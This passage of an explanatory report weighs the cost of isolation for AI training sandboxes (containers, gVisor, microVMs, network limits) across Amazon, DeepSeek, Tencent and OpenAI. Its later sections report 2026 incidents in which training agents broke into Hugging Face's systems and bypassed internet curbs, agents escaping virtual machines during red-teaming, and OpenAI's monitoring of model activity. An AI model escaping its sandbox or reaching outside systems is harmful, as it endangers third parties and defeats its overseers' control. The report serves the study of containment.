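The fourfold penalty applies only to operators that overcommit memory. If an operator reserves 8 GiB for every sandbox, a few extra megabytes per sandbox barely change how many fit. Amazon could in principle run about as many microVMs as containers on a c5d machine, provided it solved the problem of running virtual machines on rented hardware.

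### What does idle time cost?

In Amazon's sampled traces, rollout sandboxes spent 74 to 91 per cent of their lifetimes waiting for the model, and Sandman holds each sandbox's full resource reservation even while it waits.

Starting sandboxes in advance adds more idle time. In Amazon's three paired comparisons, keeping a pool of grading sandboxes ready raised the total processor time reserved for sandboxes to 2.46 times the usual amount, mostly because of idle sandboxes.

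It was unclear whether the pool sped up training. Runs with the pool reached their 24th training step 9.4 per cent sooner, but in two of the three pairs of runs, most of the lead came from a first step that was about 400 seconds shorter, far more than the pool could have saved. Over the remaining steps, runs with the pool were on average 8.7 seconds per step faster, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 38.4 seconds faster to 21.0 seconds slower.

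Part of the waste came from keeping unused sandboxes for 35 minutes. When the team replayed recorded requests with a five-minute limit, idle time fell by roughly half, and ready sandboxes still served at least about 95 per cent of requests. Even so, Amazon creates sandboxes on demand by default.

### A worked example in money

Suppose a machine like Amazon's c5d rents for $5 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration. The results below are proportional to this price. Suppose also that each rollout takes 20 minutes, a little more than the median lifetime of a DeepSeek container, so each slot on the machine serves three rollouts an hour.

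A machine running 21 sandboxes completes 63 rollouts an hour, and 1,000 rollouts cost about $79. Between $59 and $72 of that pays for time the sandboxes spend waiting for the model.

Suppose the operator overcommits and runs 210 sandboxes on the same machine. If each uses as much as Amazon's sandboxes do on average, together they need about 44 of the 96 processors and 32 GiB of memory. The cost falls to about $8 per 1,000 rollouts. If the operator then gives each sandbox its own kernel, and only a quarter as many fit, the cost rises to $32.

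| Arrangement | Sandboxes per machine | Cost per 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Full reservation | 21 | $79 |
| Overcommitted containers | 210 | $8 |
| Overcommitted microVMs | 52 | $32 |

In this example, overcommitted microVMs are cheaper than containers with full reservations. The decision to reserve or share memory affects the bill more than the choice of boundary does. The example leaves out grading sandboxes, storage and staff. It also relies on averages, and 210 sandboxes compiling at once would need far more than 44 processors.

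### How does this compare with spending on GPUs?

For three of its four groups of training runs, Amazon estimated that sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0 per cent as much as the GPUs, at list prices. Amazon gives a range because Sandman shares machines with other jobs, and the sandboxes' share of the cost depends on whether it is measured by the processors or the memory they reserved.

This is the only such comparison from the three large operators, and Amazon's sandboxes are expensive to run because it doesn't overcommit. DeepSeek's percentage may well be lower. The estimate also depends on how much GPU time a rollout uses. Amazon was training a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, mostly on 16 GPUs per run. A larger model would need more GPU time for each command, so sandboxes would be a smaller part of the total unless the tasks also became heavier.

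A slow sandbox can cost more than an idle one because it keeps GPUs waiting, and GPUs cost much more than sandboxes. Yan and colleagues measured these waits over 3,734 steps of the learner, the program that updates the model. Waiting for rollout sandboxes to start took at most 0.9 per cent of the learner's time. Waiting for a fresh grading sandbox took 4.5 to 6.8 per cent, because the trainer can't release a reward until the tests have run.

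In most of Amazon's runs, half of the GPUs were assigned to the learner. If they were idle during those waits, the lost time would be worth about 2 to 3 per cent of all GPU spending, roughly as much as the sandboxes cost. But removing the waits might not recover all of that time. Yan and colleagues warn that faster grading also changes which rollouts finish next, so these shares don't predict how much training would speed up.

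### Hosted services, own machines and rented capacity

A company can rent sandboxes from a hosted service and leave isolation, capacity and repairs to the provider. Amazon first used AgentCore Code Interpreter, a hosted service from its own cloud division. It stopped using it because of the service's limits, and Yan and colleagues don't mention price as a reason.

At the time, the service offered one size of sandbox and did not accept custom images, which software-repair tasks depend on. By default, it allowed 1,000 sessions at once and 30 requests a second to start, stop or use them. A later group of runs needed up to 1,728 simultaneous rollouts. The team obtained higher limits for starting and using sessions, but when many rollouts ended together, requests to stop sessions reached about 117 a second, and rollouts timed out.

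Amazon's experience shows that an operator needs to check a hosted service's burst limits and support for custom images before comparing prices. Amazon did not test other hosted services, so others may still be suitable for training.

Amazon had to deal with failures in the sandbox service it ran itself. In one group of 39 runs, only 69.5 per cent of recorded attempts to start an agent session obtained a sandbox. Twelve of those runs had problems with the cluster's approval system, and each retry counted as a new attempt. In the other 27 runs, 99.7 per cent of attempts succeeded. Hosted services can also fail, but the provider's engineers then have to find the fault.

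DeepSeek owns the machines for its normal load and rents more for its peaks. When DeepSeek's own machines are more than 80 per cent busy, DSec sends some new containers to cloud virtual machines. One unit uses 200 of these virtual machines, which handle about 30 per cent of the demand beyond the unit's own capacity.

This suits training because demand is uneven. If DSec's 3 million daily sandboxes lasted half an hour on average, about 62,500 would be running at a typical moment, a sixth of the peak. The half-hour is a guess based on a median of about 17 minutes and a small share that last more than three hours. Machines bought only for the peak would be mostly idle for much of the day.

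Renting requires extra storage, because DeepSeek keeps a second copy of its most-used image files in the cloud. This 30 TB copy covers the files that 70 per cent of container tasks read. Containers that need any other files have to stay on DeepSeek's own machines. Huang and colleagues don't say what the rented machines cost or how much the arrangement saves.

### Engineering work and lost fidelity

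Published accounts from Tencent, Amazon and General Reasoning describe the engineering work but not how much staff time it took. According to Tan and colleagues, after Tencent ran paired tests for its move to gVisor, AI agents analysed thousands of cases that behaved differently, and the team reviewed more than 100 of them in depth. Amazon's 41 operational problems and General Reasoning's 305 fixes must also have taken a lot of work.

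Some changes were small. DeepSeek, for instance, modified only 30 lines of Docker's code to combine image layers as a container starts. The rest of the system probably costs more, including the software that places sandboxes, controls access and recovers from faults. Later operators may spend less because some of Tencent's fixes are already in gVisor, DeepSeek has released its microVM storage software, and Amazon plans to release much of Sandman.

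Containment can reduce a sandbox's fidelity, which is how closely it behaves like the computer a task expects. The measured loss is small for ordinary coding tasks. After Tencent's fixes, the overall pass rate in gVisor almost matched the rate in ordinary containers. Blocking outgoing traffic affects 11 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and dropping them would remove 2.2 per cent of the collection.

Finding such tasks with Amazon's check before training would cost between $7 and $17 per 500 tasks checked, at the prices in the example above and with full reservations.

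The loss is much harder to estimate for agents that have to use websites, because an operator that cuts off the internet has to provide a substitute.

### When training stops

The most prominent pauses of 2026 followed network incidents, in which agents reached computers outside the systems they were supposed to stay in. Crashed kernels and corrupted filesystems did not cause these pauses, so their cost is evidence about the value of network containment, but much weaker evidence about whether each sandbox needs its own kernel.

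In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research clusters. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately for each kind of work whether to let it resume.

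OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The incident was one reason. Another was early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't say how much they cost.

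OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a model in training again gained internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that the pause also covered evaluation and other tool use by the company's most capable models. *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed frontier training on 1 October.

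If the affected GPUs had sat idle for all eleven days, the pause would have wasted about 3 per cent of a year's spending on them, roughly the share of GPU spending that Amazon's sandboxes cost. The actual waste was probably smaller, because a company can give idle GPUs other work, and OpenAI was using agents to test its defences during the pause. But a delay costs more than GPU time, because the company still has to pay its staff and the model starts earning money later.

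Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It has begun restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

### Replacing the internet with a saved copy

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that, as a longer-term change, the company now trains its frontier models in an "offline world". Agents can still use browsers and other applications, but they work with saved and indexed web pages and can't contact live sites.

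According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". That is plausible for many coding tasks, since a saved copy can include documentation and packages. Web agents are harder to train offline because a live shop changes its prices, rejects a form or asks a user to log in again, and a saved page can reproduce this only if someone builds a simulation. A web agent trained offline might therefore handle real sites less well. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* notes that nobody yet knows how well the approach will work compared with training on the open internet.

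Keeping the training environment offline takes continuing work. OpenAI had left connections open to some services for measurements, logs and logins. It then had its own agents attack the environment to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services". They also found flaws that let them escape from virtual machines. OpenAI has fixed many of the faults and reserved "substantial compute" for more red-teaming, without saying how much.

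OpenAI uses automated detectors to check its models' activity and pass anything suspicious to larger models for investigation. In August, the company said that this monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and that the figure varied a great deal between kinds of work.

If Amazon had the same monitoring costs as OpenAI, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to its GPU spending, because about half of its GPUs run the model during rollouts. That is 2.5 to 6 times what its sandboxes cost. Amazon's real figure could be far from this, because OpenAI's models and methods are different, but monitoring an agent may easily cost more than running its sandbox.

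### How much isolation is worth buying?

Operators that use lighter boundaries give practical reasons for them. Tan and colleagues describe gVisor as "significantly cheaper" than microVMs and quicker to start, but they publish no prices. The size of the saving is uncertain because their comparison assumes that microVMs need bare metal, and Amazon has run them without it. Amazon justifies using a shared kernel by pointing to the hardware and network rules it already has.

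Huang and colleagues argue that stronger isolation usually means slower starts and more memory use, so DeepSeek varies the level by task, using containers for software repair and microVMs for security work.

A rough calculation supports this division. Amazon's sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0 per cent as much as its GPUs. Packing ten times as many on each machine would cut that to 0.17 to 0.4 per cent. Using microVMs at a quarter of that density would raise it to 0.7 to 1.6 per cent, so their extra kernels would cost 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of GPU spending. They would pay for themselves if they prevented the loss of the same percentage of rollouts, assuming that each lost rollout wastes all of its GPU time.

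If 1,000 containers share a kernel, losses reach that level when about 5 to 12 sandboxes per million crash the kernel. Amazon's incomplete records suggest a rate below 2.5 per million, which would make sharing a kernel slightly cheaper for ordinary bug fixing. The rate could easily exceed the threshold if agents practise attacking software, or if a model has learned a behaviour that crashes the kernel.

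The calculation probably makes sharing look better than it is, because it leaves out the time engineers spend on each crash and the damage to training when a trainer scores the lost rollouts as zero. But if crashes interrupt rollouts halfway through on average, they waste only half as much GPU time, and the threshold doubles. Another option is to share each kernel among fewer containers. With 50 containers per kernel, the threshold is 20 times as high, at roughly 100 to 240 crashes per million.

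OpenAI has different reasons for spending more. It is concerned that a model might attack other people's systems, a harm that a count of lost rollouts doesn't include. It now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and the strictest safeguards for Astra and for all work involving hacking. It also wants to ensure that breaking into one part of the system isn't enough to reach the internet.

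Some people who have worked at OpenAI doubt that complete separation is practical. Steven Adler, a former researcher there, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, according to UNN. He called this "a huge overhead" and was not convinced that the security benefit would justify it for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, also quoted by UNN, said that training needs access to many tools and resources, while thousands of researchers keep changing the environments.

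Adler objects to separating whole data centres, which goes much further than giving agents a saved copy of the web. Under OpenAI's approach, researchers can keep their own connections while the agents lose theirs. That is a more reasonable burden, though the company has still had to stop training, build the saved copy and keep searching for gaps.

Such measures would probably be excessive for an operator training a weaker model on ordinary repairs. In that case, a shared kernel is a defensible way to save money, because the operator bears most of the loss when it fails. Open network access is harder to defend, since a failure can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Basic restrictions such as Amazon's two network guards also cost little, although they might not stop a model as capable as Astra.
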